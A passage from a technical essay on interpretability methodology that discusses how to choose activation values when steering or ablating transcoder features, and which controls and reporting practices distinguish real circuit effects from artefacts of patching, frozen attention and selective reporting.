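Two small experiments can show how a given version of the library handles an intervention. The first sets a feature to the activation it already has. If the logits change, the software is rebuilding the MLP outputs from the transcoder and dropping the reconstruction errors. If they don't change, the errors are still there, but either the transcoder or the original MLP could be computing the response. The second changes a CLT feature at an early layer and records the MLP output that a later layer adds to the residual stream. Under constrained patching, this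 equals the output from the original run plus the change in the feature's decoder contribution. Under iterative patching, it also includes the changes in the decoder contributions of every other feature whose activation changed, which the experimenter can calculate from the returned activations. If the output matches neither, the original MLP has probably added its own response.

The answer may also depend on which backend the user chooses. The library has two backends, the packages that run the model and its hooks, and each has its own source file for interventions. Hanna and colleagues warn in the package description that the newer one, NNSight, is experimental and may lack some functions of the default. Their transcoders for Gemma 3, a later family of Google models, work only with NNSight, so anyone injecting features into those models should check that NNSight supports the chosen mode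 before comparing the results with Anthropic's.

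## What activation value should the feature be given?

The best value depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Setting a feature to zero tests whether the output depends on what the feature contributes on this prompt. Setting it to a large multiple tests whether the model responds to the feature's direction at all, which supports a weaker claim about the circuit. Researchers have no standard rule. Ameisen and colleagues call their choices somewhat ad hoc and based on what they saw in experiments.

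### What each value tests

In this example, a per-layer transcoder feature has activation 4 on the prompt under study and 8 on a second prompt. Its highest activation in a large sample of text is 20. Its decoder vector has length 0.5, and the residual stream has length 60 at the layer where the feature writes. The entries below describe the vector that each choice of activation value adds.

| New value | Change in activation | Length of added vector | Share of the stream's length |
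|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | 2 | 3% |
| −1 times the original (−4) | −8 | 4 | 7% |
| −5 times the original (−20) | −24 | 12 | 20% |
| Value on the second prompt (8) | +4 | 2 | 3% |
| Highest known value (20) | +16 | 8 | 13% |
| Twice the highest value (40) | +36 | 18 | 30% |

A steering factor $M$ changes a feature's activation $a$ by $(M-1)\,a$. So a factor of −5 is three times as large an intervention as a factor of −1, which is twice as large as setting the feature to zero.

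Setting the feature to **zero** shows what the model does without the feature's contribution. Nearly every feature is at zero on nearly every token, so this is the only way to suppress a feature while keeping it at a value it normally takes. It is also the simplest to compare with the graph, where the predicted drop in each later feature's input is the weight of the edge connecting the two features. Ameisen and colleagues used zero when they ablated every feature in 20 graphs.

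Setting the feature to **the negative of its original value** changes the activation twice as much as setting it to zero. This doubles the predicted effect, as long as the model responds in proportion, and makes weak effects easier to see. But the model then receives a reversed signal instead of no signal.

The addition experiments by Ameisen and colleagues suggest that giving a feature a negative value can do more than remove its information. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95, and its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers set the features for a number ending in 6 to −1 times their original value, the model confidently answered 98. If it had only lost the information about the 6, we might expect it to hesitate between several last digits, but it behaved more as if it had received a different digit. Adding 9 to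 9 would also give an answer ending in 8, but the researchers warn against interpreting the result this way, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would give an answer ending in 2. The tens digit stayed correct both times, which supports the claim that the paths are separate.

**A larger negative multiple** tests whether the output responds to a strong push along this direction. It is useful when the feature's effect is otherwise too small to measure. The result doesn't show how much the feature normally contributes unless the experimenter also knows how the effect changes with the size of the push.

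**Using the feature's value from another prompt** tests whether the feature accounts for a difference between the two prompts. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California features in Haiku, as Hanna and colleagues did in Gemma, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the model looks up the capital from an intermediate representation of the state, because the rest of the circuit still produced the matching capital when only that step was replaced.

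Lindsey and colleagues tried similar swaps with places that aren't US states, and some of these needed larger injections. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt. That is plausible, but larger injections would also be needed if the replacement features had shorter decoder vectors, or if the researchers had found fewer of them. Experimenters can't use injection size to distinguish these explanations without first expressing it in common units.

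Setting the feature to **a multiple of its typical or highest activation** tests whether the feature is enough to produce an effect. Because the value is relative to the feature's own scale, "twice the typical value" is meaningful for any feature. The highest value is less stable than the typical one, since it can come from a single odd token and tends to rise as the sample of text grows. The experimenter also has to specify whether the typical value includes tokens where the feature is inactive, because including them brings the average close to zero for nearly all features.

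**An inactive feature** must be set to a specific value rather than scaled, because zero times any factor is still zero. If the feature is active on another prompt, its value there is the natural choice. The feature's JumpReLU threshold sets a lower limit, because the transcoder cannot produce negative activations or positive ones below the threshold. When Ameisen and colleagues add a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often use activations significantly greater than the feature's typical ones.

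### Why the same number means different things

What enters the model is the change in activation times the decoder vector, and its relative size at layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{|a^* - a|\;\|d^{\,\ell}\|}{\|h^\ell\|}$$

where $\|d^{\,\ell}\|$ is the length of the decoder vector for that layer and $\|h^\ell\|$ is the length of the residual stream at the same position.

Suppose feature A's activation changes by 5 and its decoder vector has length 0.4, while feature B, from a different transcoder, changes by 0.5 and has a decoder vector of length 4. Both interventions add a vector of length 2, which is 4% of a residual stream vector of length 50, although the activation changes differ by a factor of ten.

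The second difference is depth. If the stream grows by 10% per layer, it reaches about 157 after twelve more layers, and the same vector of length 2 is only 1.3% of it. Matching the original 4% at that depth would require changing feature A's activation by nearly 16 instead of 5. Ameisen and colleagues cite Heimersheim and Turner's conjecture that models grow their streams this way because a layer can write new information at a larger magnitude to outweigh old information instead of deleting it.

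A cross-layer feature adds a third difference, the number of layers its decoders cover. Suppose feature A is a CLT feature that writes a vector of length 0.4 per unit of activation at each of four layers. If the four vectors are parallel, changing the activation by 5 adds a total vector of length 8. If they are perpendicular, the total has length 4. The stream has length 67 by the fourth layer, so these totals are 12% and 6% of it. The sparsity penalty is the same in both cases because the joined decoder vector has length 0.8 either way. The experimenter should therefore measure the sum of the feature's writes over the layers in the patching range. A range that covers only two of the four layers would halve the parallel total.

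Dividing by the stream's length puts interventions on a common scale, but interventions of the same relative size can still differ in effect, because the effect also depends on which later features respond to the injected direction. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, observed that two features can both be active on a prompt while only one affects the output. For each feature, they ranked the later features it connects to by how strongly its decoder vectors overlap with the later feature's encoder vector, weighted by how much the two features are active together. Giving this ranking to a language model modestly improved its predictions of which feature would have a steering effect.

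Jacopin's rhyme experiments on Gemma 2 2B show how little the raw injection strength determines the effect. Every injection with the smaller CLT used a strength of 10, across 136 pairs of a prompt and an injected word. The highest probability reached was 0.986, for "at". The injected word reached a probability of at least 0.1 in nine pairs and stayed below one in a million in 98. The probability of "city" ended at about 2 in 100 trillion.

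For the larger CLT, Jacopin attributes many of the weak results to decoder vectors that are short at the output layer. Dividing by length would correct for this. For the smaller CLT, the weak results came mostly from features whose decoder vectors didn't point closely at any one word, and no choice of activation value can fix that. In an earlier attempt, Jacopin chose features by the dot product between their decoder vectors and the target word's embedding, which favours long vectors. At high strengths, these vectors overwhelmed the residual stream and the model produced garbage.

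The same problem occurs without transcoders. The library candle-mi includes a replication of work by Maar and colleagues, who steer rhymes with a contrastive vector, the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. The length of this vector varied tenfold across the three models tested, so the multiplier of 1.5 that Maar and colleagues used for all models didn't carry over between them. In the Llama models, stronger steering steadily reduced the measured effect, while in Gemma it increased the effect up to a multiplier of 1.0 and then reduced it.

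### What experimenters have used

Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a supernode to −1 times its original value in both the acronym and the addition experiments. This was enough to show most of the predicted structure on the acronym prompt. Suppressing the features for a word reduced the activation of the features for saying its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activation of "say DA_".

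Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at that strength barely affected the "DAG" logit. Ameisen and colleagues give two reasons for the weak effect of "say _A". It contains only one feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and it acts on the logit indirectly, through "say DA_". The logit did respond when they suppressed "say _A" at −5 instead.

The first reason can be checked with arithmetic. If six features had equal activations and parallel decoder vectors, setting all of them to −1 times their original activations would change the residual stream by 12 times one feature's contribution. Setting a single such feature to −5 times its original activation would change the stream by six times its contribution, which is half as much. By this estimate, the higher factor makes the "say _A" experiment more comparable with the "say D_" experiment. But it doesn't show that the two supernodes matter equally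 on the prompt, because the model itself has only one "say _A" feature active, at its ordinary value.

Experiments on open models have used a wide range of values. Hanna and Ameisen set planned-word features in Qwen-3 to zero to suppress them and to five times their usual activation to strengthen them. In Gemma 2 2B, Hanna and colleagues set Spanish features to −2 times their original activation and Texas features to −4 times, which are changes of −3 and −5 times the original. On the Dallas prompt, they set California features to 10 times their activation on the Oakland prompt. Those features were presumably inactive there before, so their activation rose by the full amount.

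Jacopin's strengths, 10 in Gemma and 10 or 15 in Llama 3.2 1B, are fixed multiples of the decoder vector, so mistakes in reading activations don't affect them. According to a correction to the paper, one exploratory analysis ran the CLT's encoder on the stream after the MLP instead of before it, which made the reported activations meaningless. The injection results didn't depend on those activations. An experimenter who had set a feature to −1 times such an activation would have had to redo the experiment. But a fixed strength can't be compared with an edge in a graph unless the experimenter also knows the feature's activation.

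### Why experimenters overshoot

Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features well below zero to change the model's prediction meaningfully, although setting a feature to zero should be enough if it really caused the output. They suspect that the features do play the roles shown in the graph, but that the experiments capture the mechanism incompletely.

Other parts of their paper are consistent with this. They discuss the choice of factor together with the variance that the CLT leaves unexplained. They note that a feature's entire effect is hard to measure with a constrained range because the range has to stop somewhere. They also group features into supernodes because they see each feature as a partial contributor to a component of the mechanism.

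A small calculation shows what overshooting does if they are right. Suppose the model writes a total amount along some direction, and the features under test account for a share $s$ of it. The rest is in the reconstruction error or in features that the experimenter left out. Setting the features to $M$ times their original value removes the whole amount when

$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

If the features account for half of the total, multiplying their activations by −1 cancels it. The factor needed is −3 if they account for a quarter and −5 if they account for a sixth. It is zero only if they account for everything. A negative factor can therefore be a reasonable correction for an incomplete set of features, even though no single feature could have a negative activation.

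The value of $s$ on a given prompt is unknown. If $s$ is one half, a factor of −5 takes the total from 1 to −2, so the model receives twice the normal signal with its sign reversed. The missing part also may not lie along the features' decoder vectors, in which case no factor removes it. Large values can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the circuit, so a success at −5 is weaker evidence than one at zero.

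### Trying several values

Trying a range of values and plotting the response is more informative than testing one value. In the rhyme experiments, Jacopin varied the strength from 0 to 20 and recorded how much attention heads shifted towards or away from the injection position. The shift grew roughly in proportion to the strength and levelled off at about 15. Doubling or halving a strength of 10 would therefore still change the result.

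Factual recall behaved differently. Jacopin took the difference between the residual streams on a France prompt and a Germany prompt, and added a multiple of it to the stream on the France prompt. Below about 1.2 times the full difference, later layers absorbed the change within one or two layers. Above that, the model's answer could switch from "Paris" to "Berlin". These vectors came from the whole stream instead of a transcoder, but if feature injections behave similarly, testing only one moderate value on a factual prompt could show no effect when a slightly larger value would show a large one.

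The value that works also depends on what else the experimenter changes. On a single Gemma prompt, Jacopin found that injecting the feature for "around" without suppressing the competing "-out" features shifted the most affected attention head 13 times less than doing both. This matters for the Llama results because 36 of the 47 pairs in the first sweep had no suitable features to suppress and used injection alone. The same strength of 15 therefore covers two rather different interventions. The best value can also vary between features of the same model. In the crosscoder sprint, the best scales for two such features differed by a factor of four.

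Raising the activation value can't always make up for injecting the feature too late. In the test with the "back" feature, Jacopin first pushed Gemma towards "around" and then injected "back" from layer 23 onwards at up to twice the strength. The model didn't switch, and the probability of "around" rose. Jacopin takes this as evidence that the earlier commitment is irrevocable, and also notes that the shift in the main attention head stayed the same. That shift couldn't have changed, because the head is in layer 21 and has already run when the model reaches layer 23.

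### One experiment, several probabilities

The rhyme experiments started as a replication of a result by Lindsey and colleagues, in which Haiku was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit", injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem, and tried this intervention at different tokens. It affected the final word only when applied at the line break before the second line. In Jacopin's open models, the effective position is the last token of the prompt, and in later experiments the same intervention did nothing at the line break.

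The published size of the effect varies. The default example in candle-mi injects a feature for "that" into Llama 3.2 1B. According to the README of candle-mi 0.1.2, this raises the probability of "that" to 0.98, but the READMEs of versions 0.1.13 and 0.1.14 give 0.69 for the same command. Jacopin's paper reports 0.834 from a first sweep and 0.777 from a second with regrouped rhymes. The paper lists a strength of 15 for the Llama sweep, but 10 in the command for reproducing the preset example. For Gemma, candle-mi's *Examples*, the guide to the programs in version 0.1.7, gives about 0.7 for "around", while the paper reports 0.457 on its worked example and 0.483 on the best prompt.

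The READMEs don't explain the drop from 0.98 to 0.69 or give the strength used for either number. The cause could be a change in the strength, the prompt, the set of suppressed features or the code, and the change wouldn't have to be large. In Jacopin's second sweep, "that" started from a probability of about 6 in a million. Raising the probability from there to 0.98 increases the log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, by 15.9, and raising it to 0.69 increases them by 12.9. If the README examples started from the same baseline, the later injection had about 80% of the earlier one's effect on log-odds. If log-odds also rose in proportion to strength, a strength of 8 instead of 10 would explain the whole drop.

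The two Gemma figures are closer still. From a baseline of 5 in 100 million, reaching 0.7 takes a shift in log-odds only 6% larger than reaching 0.457. The injection therefore has an enormous effect in all of these versions. The probabilities differ because they fall in the middle of the range, where a small change in log-odds changes the probability a lot. An experimenter who wants others to reproduce a result would do better to publish the change in the logit or log-odds, together with the strength, the decoder lengths and the layers written to.

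### The control in Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a website where people look up features and generate attribution graphs without writing code. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that users could also steer from the graph. They select a feature or a supernode and set a steering strength. If a feature isn't in the graph, they search for it, select it and a token position, and set the strength.

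Lin illustrates this with the Dallas prompt. Steering negatively on the features for "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and steering negatively on the Texas features made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature gave "Sacramento". Lin considers results like these pretty strong evidence for the circuit, though not proof.

The announcement doesn't define the unit of the strength. It could be a multiple of the feature's activation, a target value or an amount to add. If the feature is inactive on the prompt, as the California feature presumably is on the Dallas prompt, any multiple of its activation there is zero, so at least that case needs another unit. The sign can also cause confusion, since Ameisen and colleagues describe the same acronym experiment once as steering with a factor of −1 and once as an inhibition factor of 1.

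A user can find out what a tool's strength setting means by finding the value that leaves the output unchanged when the feature is active. If that value is 1, the strength is a steering factor. If it equals the feature's activation, the strength is a target value. If it is 0, the tool adds either a fixed multiple of the decoder vector or a multiple of the feature's current contribution. The user can tell these two apart by steering at −1. Adding −1 times the current contribution switches the feature off, which may change the output noticeably, whereas subtracting one decoder vector when the activation is 50 would have almost no effect.

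## How can these choices produce the effect the circuit predicts?

An injection's effect can match the graph's prediction even when the original model computes its answer in some other way. For direct edges, arithmetic alone can guarantee the match. Late end layers, large steering factors and settings chosen after seeing the results make a match much more likely. For each of these choices, a control can test whether it produced the match, and several studies from 2026 have run such controls.

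### Direct edges

A feature's pre-activation is its total input before the threshold applies. In the local replacement model, this is the sum of the feature's incoming edges. The edge from a source to a target can be written $A = a\,w$, where $a$ is the source's activation and $w$ is the rest of the edge formula.

Suppose an experimenter sets the source to $a^*$ by constrained patching, over every layer from the source's own to the last one before the target reads. With attention patterns and normalisation also frozen, everything between source and target is linear, so the target's pre-activation $h$ changes by

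$$\Delta h = (a^* - a)\sum_{\ell} (d^{\,\ell})^{\top} J\, W_{enc} = (a^* - a)\,w = (M-1)\,A$$

where $M$ is the steering factor. This is the graph's own edge weight with a multiplier in front. The way the original MLPs would respond doesn't appear in it.

For example, if a target has a pre-activation of 10 and 4 of that comes from the source, setting the source to its negative changes the target by −8, to 2. In a free run, the MLPs between the two features might add back 5, leaving the target at 7, but the constrained experiment would still give 2.

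The injection could produce the predicted effect even if the transcoder were wrong. If someone replaced the source's decoder vectors with random ones, the edge weight and the vectors that the experimenter injects would both change, and the measured effect would still match the prediction.

A large enough negative factor can also switch off any target that has a positive edge from the source. If the threshold in the example is 1, a factor of −1.25 is enough. If the edge were only 0.5, it would take a factor of −17 to switch the target off.

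The arithmetic determines the pre-activation, while experimenters usually report the activation. Some dictionaries use a TopK rule, which keeps only the $k$ features with the highest pre-activations, so a feature can switch off because another feature's pre-activation rose above its own. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that graphs for TopK autoencoders predict activations after an intervention far better if the calculation selects the active features again. But this selection is also calculated from the dictionary's weights, so it doesn't make a confirmed edge stronger evidence about the model.

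Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that steering experiments with frozen attention are "nearly forced" to confirm direct interactions, and that confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention's end layer is the target's encoder layer. They reply that the experiments really test knock-on effects further along the chain.

That is right, but a feature further along the chain can also receive a direct effect. Suppose the target in the example, B, excites a later feature C, whose pre-activation is 9. Of this, 5 comes from B, 1 directly from the source and 3 from elsewhere. When the source is set to its negative, B falls from 10 to 2. The graph then predicts that C loses 4 through B and 2 directly, and so falls to 3. If the range ends just before B's layer and covers all the source's writes, only the direct loss of 2 is guaranteed by arithmetic. C would therefore fall from 9 to 7 even if the original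 MLPs did nothing that the graph attributes to B. C's fall is evidence for the chain only if it is larger than 2, so the experimenter has to calculate the direct loss and subtract it.

An experiment can also be guaranteed to show no effect. On the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing the "sport" features had little effect on the Michael Jordan features, which Ameisen and colleagues count as support for two parallel paths. But the Michael Jordan features are at the name, which comes before the word "sport", and attention only carries information forward, so suppressing the "sport" features could not have changed them. The reverse experiment, suppressing the Michael Jordan features and measuring the "sport" features, could have contradicted the claim.

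### Writing the answer directly

Logits also receive direct edges, and when the end layer is late, most of the measured effect may come from those edges, as it did in the XOR network when the range covered both layers.

The problem is worst for features that promote a particular token, because their decoder vectors point towards that token's logit. Injecting a "say Austin" feature at ten times its usual strength will raise the "Austin" logit without any contribution from later MLPs. This shows that the decoder vector points towards "Austin", which was already clear from the feature's label.

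In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), the decoder vectors used for steering lay almost entirely along the logit of the action they were meant to promote. Only 0.032% to 7.47% of their length pointed elsewhere, so steering with them was nearly the same as raising the logit. A stricter experiment compared naturally active features with an optimised fixed direction and eight random dictionaries selected in the same way. Every method had the same limit on how much it could change the output distribution. The best learned intervention beat the strongest control by only 2.44% of the largest achievable improvement, short of the 5% that the researchers had required in advance.

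One control is to subtract the result of a direct-effects run. Another is to change only features from an earlier step, not the features that promote the output. Birardi and Paulo (2026) provide data on the second control in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They asked Gemma 2 2B two-step questions, such as the capital of the state that contains a given city, or the author of the book in which a given character appears. They grouped CLT features by concept, then suppressed the features for one answer's chain and amplified those for another's. They counted a swap as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation.

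On the book questions, changing only the author features redirected the answer in 10.0% of 90 swaps, while changing only the book features redirected it in 63.3%. Most of the effect therefore came from the step before the answer. On the state capitals, the rates were closer, at 24.1% for the state features and 19.8% for the capital features. Book features amplified 20 times may still directly raise the probability of the author's name to some extent, so a direct-effects run would be useful here too.

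Birardi and Paulo did not freeze attention, because freezing it forces some direct effects. But they added the decoder vectors at all the later layers without freezing the MLP outputs, so double counting may have enlarged the effects.

### Large writes in any direction

Injecting a large enough vector in any direction disturbs a model's output. If the graph predicts that suppressing a feature will remove the answer, and the answer disappears, the experimenter needs to know whether injecting an unrelated vector of the same size would also have removed it.

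For each swap, Birardi and Paulo drew random sets of features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer as the labelled set. They also built sets by adding the most influential features in the graph, regardless of concept, until the total influence matched that of the labelled set. In the table below, the redirection figures use the best setting found for each swap. The suppression figures, which show how often the original answer disappeared, use one default setting.

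| Questions | Redirected: labelled | Redirected: random | Redirected: influence-matched | Suppressed: labelled | Suppressed: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% | 37.8% | 74.4% |

Random sets of features removed the original answer in 74 to 88% of cases, more often than the labelled sets did on three of the four kinds of question, but they almost never produced the intended new answer. Removing an answer is therefore weak evidence for a circuit, at least with writes this large, and producing a specific new answer is much stronger evidence. The random sets matched the labelled sets in the number of features and their layers, but not in the length of the vectors written. This difference is less of a concern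 because the random writes were clearly large enough to disrupt the model.

The same question applies to Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026). *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* builds two kinds of CLT graph for the same prompts, one explaining the next token and one explaining how strongly the model represents a concept such as toxicity. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed the top token in 92 to 100% of cases. Removing those found only in the concept graph changed it in none of the cases for toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, and in 25% for truthfulness. This comparison helps, but the two sets can differ in size and in how much they write to the residual stream. Removing a random set matched on both would show how much of the 92 to 100% is specific to the circuit. Removing features disturbs the model less than amplifying others 20-fold, so the random rate may be well below Birardi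 and Paulo's.

A control for a CLT feature has to match the length of $(a^* - a)\,d^{\,\ell}$ at every layer of the range. Even then, if the feature's writes are nearly parallel and the control's are not, the control's writes will add up to a shorter vector. Applying the same random rotation to all of the feature's decoder vectors avoids this, because it preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

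The length of the stream also varies between tokens. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes adding a vector of length 1,000 to a Qwen model's stream. The stream's average length over the prompt was 1,577, so it should have become about 18% longer. It became 57% longer because its length averaged only about 840 at generated tokens. As controls, the study uses the same coefficient for an unrelated feature and for up to 50 random directions, and measures how much each changes the stream's length and direction.

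Steering with a random direction can change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers stories with a direction found by a classifier and uses one random direction as a control. The random direction lowered the rate of the story event being measured by 6.58 percentage points at strength 16 and by 7.81 at strength 32. But the classifier's direction had a much larger effect. At strength 32 it raised the rate by 33.88 points relative to the random direction, and lowered it by 24.88 when reversed. Without this control, an effect of seven points could have come mostly from disturbing the model. The study tested only one random direction, and others could have larger or smaller effects.

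*Many Are My Names* (2026) compares 50 random directions per layer with SAE features, scaling each direction using a peak activation sampled from real features. At the three layers studied, 69%, 77% and 85% of the random directions had no distinct effect on the generated text, compared with 26%, 26% and 21% of the real features. Because 15 to 31% of the random directions still had some consistent effect, an experimenter who sees a recognisable change after steering one feature might also have seen one after steering a random direction.

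An injected decoder vector can also easily have a larger effect on a later feature than a random vector does. In a stream of 2,304 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/48, or 0.02, with any given direction. If a decoder vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the later feature's encoder vector, its direct effect will be about ten times that of a random vector of the same length. This difference follows from the edge, so the comparison adds nothing to the arithmetic in the previous example.

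An unrelated feature that is active on the same prompt is a stricter control, because it writes in a direction the model uses. If the injected feature promotes a token, another token-promoting feature is a suitable control.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses random directions as a control, matching them to the steering vector by how much they disrupt the model instead of by length. It scales them until they change the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, measured by KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Over 109 settings fixed beforehand, the steering vectors had a mean gain of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the gains from this control and two others stayed near zero. The steering vectors were computed from contrasting examples and were not dictionary features, but the same control would work for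 an injection.

### Picking the setting that works

An experimenter who sweeps over end layers and reports only the best one leaves out the other results. Ameisen and colleagues did this in their acronym experiments. They list it as a limitation and add that the graphs' predictions are much more detailed than such experiments can test.

Trying many end layers can mislead. Suppose an unrelated feature has a 5% chance of changing the output noticeably at any one end layer. If the results at ten end layers were independent, the chance of a noticeable change at one or more of them would be about 40%. Neighbouring end layers give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but finding out how much lower requires running the same sweep on unrelated features.

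Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, swept the steering factor and end layer for their controls as well as for the features they were testing. They edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, for instance moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and compared the attribution graphs before and after. Features that appeared should support the new answer, and features that disappeared should support the old one. They then used constrained patching on these features in the unedited model and reported each set, including the controls, at its own best steering factor and end layer. The control sets were the same size and were chosen at random, by activation or by influence in the whole graph.

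Over 24 edits, the top 5% of the appearing features raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the control, the most influential features in the graph. The disappearing features lowered the old answer's logit by 42.4, but this is not strong support for the selected features because the influential ones lowered it by 41.3. After a filter removed features that changed little more than they did on unrelated prompts, the influential features lowered it more, by 35.3 compared with 24.8. Changes this large are also far more than it takes to remove an answer, so both sets were probably disrupting the model.

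The experimenter doesn't need the sweep if they fix the end layer in advance. If the graph doesn't suggest a clear layer, they can choose one using some prompts and report results on others.

Raising the steering factor until the output changes, as Ameisen and colleagues did with "say _A", is the same kind of selection. There are good reasons to use large factors, but a search that stops at the first success will sometimes succeed with the wrong features too. When Birardi and Paulo searched for a better multiplier for their random sets, the success rate rose from 1.5% to 7.6% on the products questions and by at most about one percentage point on the other three kinds of question.

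They also found that multipliers of 50, 100 and 200 produced no new successes on 80 swaps that had narrowly failed, and that most of the successful multipliers from the search clustered near 2.4 and 6.9. The search therefore couldn't force the intended answer just by raising the multiplier, but it could still force the old answer out, which is why a factor search matters more for suppression experiments.

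Choosing which features to change had a larger effect than choosing the multiplier. On the state capitals, changing the state and capital features in every swap succeeded 43.6% of the time. Choosing the best of seven combinations for each swap raised this to 69.8%, and then searching for a better multiplier raised it to 72.8%. The labelled sets had more chances to succeed than the random sets, which had only three draws per swap. But random success rates were near zero, so a few more draws would probably not have closed the gap.

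Such choices also made a large difference when the researchers tested sets of the 21, 100 or 200 most influential features on the Dallas question. In an early version, these sets inherited the concept labels and could use the best of the seven combinations. They succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the source states. Run as single sets, they succeeded for 6%, 12% and 2%. The labels probably explain part of the difference, since a set with shuffled labels had the same seven combinations and never succeeded. But the ranking of the methods would have looked very different if the researchers had published only the early version.

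Mazur and colleagues guarded against selection at an earlier stage, by keeping any graph that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. They inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs for their image model. For ten of the experiments, annotators chose from a fixed set of answers to a question without knowing which condition they were looking at. One experiment tried to override the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same intervention budget, features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than features chosen for being active together with the target.

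Reporting results at several factors, including small ones, shows readers whether an effect depends on a large change. For small changes, the gradient of the output gives a prediction that can be checked. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* found that gradients closely tracked the effects of small steering steps. When setting a single SAE feature to zero changed the output, the gradient had predicted the sign of the change in 91 to 97% of cases. A transcoder feature's effect is better evidence if it has the predicted sign at a factor of 0.9 and grows steadily as the factor falls to −1 than if it appears only at −5.

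## How can these choices hide an effect that is there?

An injection can leave the output unchanged even when the graph correctly describes the original model. The experimenter may have fixed the layers or attention patterns that would have carried the effect, changed only some of the features that represent a concept, or recorded a feature that stays at zero until its input crosses a threshold. Later layers can also make up for what the injection removed. A null result is weak evidence until the experimenter has checked for each of these causes.

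### Fixed layers overwrite the response

Constrained patching fixes MLP outputs to prevent double counting, but this can also remove a real effect of the edit. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the experimenter changes a layer 1 feature over layers 1 to 5. A layer 3 feature responds, but the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 still contain its old contribution.

This can mislead, as a made-up example shows. Feature A at layer 1 supplies 4 of the 5 units of input to feature B at layer 3. B adds 0.2 per unit of its activation to the input of feature C at layer 8 through each of layers 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 3. A also adds 0.2 directly to C's input through each of layers 1 to 5, for a total of 1. C's input is therefore 4, above its threshold of 1.5. The graph predicts that setting A to zero will lower B to 1 and C's input to 0.6, which switches C off.

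The entries below show what a constrained run would measure if the graph is right and each layer computes its share independently of the others.

| End layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A's direct contribution to C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Loss of B's contribution to C | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C's remaining input | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

B falls to 1 in every column. An experimenter who ends the range at layer 5 therefore sees the intervention on A lower B as predicted while C stays active, and might conclude that B has no link to C, even though ending the range at layer 2 switches C off. In a real model the overwriting may be only partial, because the MLPs after the range still run and can respond to the loss of A.

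The experimenter can check for this by moving the end layer down to the last layer before B reads its input. If B is a supernode spread over many layers, they can instead split the test in two, first changing A and measuring B, then changing B and measuring the effects beyond C.

### Frozen attention locks the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the attribution graph, the answer comes from features for tokens that follow "(B)". The graph shows that the model copied the letter from there, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct.

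Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark a correct answer. Activating them on answer C makes the model answer "C". But if the experimenter freezes the attention patterns, activating the features doesn't change the answer, so the choice must depend on where the model attends. These features would therefore seem not to matter under the usual procedure for testing a graph, which freezes attention.

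The reason lies in how an attention head sets its weights. It computes a score for each pair of positions from the residual stream at both,

$$\text{score}(q,k) = h_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, h_k$$

where $h_q$ is the stream at the position doing the attending (the query side), $h_k$ the stream at the position it may attend to (the key side), and $W_{QK}$ a fixed matrix. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose the "correct answer" features add 3 to the score for 1945 and the other two answers score 0. The weights are then about 0.91 for 1945 and 0.05 for each of the others, so the head copies "B". Moving the features to 1865 moves the 0.91 there too, and the head copies "C". With frozen weights, the head keeps attending to 1945 whatever the features do.

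Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. On the World War II question, they found that a fairly small group of heads relied on "correct answer" features on the key side. They tested this by weakening those features on the tokens of answer B and strengthening them on the tokens of A or C. Their features came from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, not from the CLT used for the original graph.

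In a second example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues suppressed features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the first "Sally", but only in the input that a chosen set of heads used to compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. The original graph shows a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" token to the "Sally" logit, but that edge would be there whatever made the heads attend to that position.

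Repeating the injection with attention unfrozen can show whether freezing it hid the effect. If the effect appears only in the unfrozen run, the feature works by changing attention patterns. This explains the null result but doesn't confirm any edge of the graph, because the edges are computed with attention patterns held fixed. A large injection can also disturb many unrelated heads, so an unrelated feature injected at the same size should be tested both with attention frozen and with it unfrozen. Unfreezing only the suspected heads is a narrower test.

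### The concept lies partly in other features

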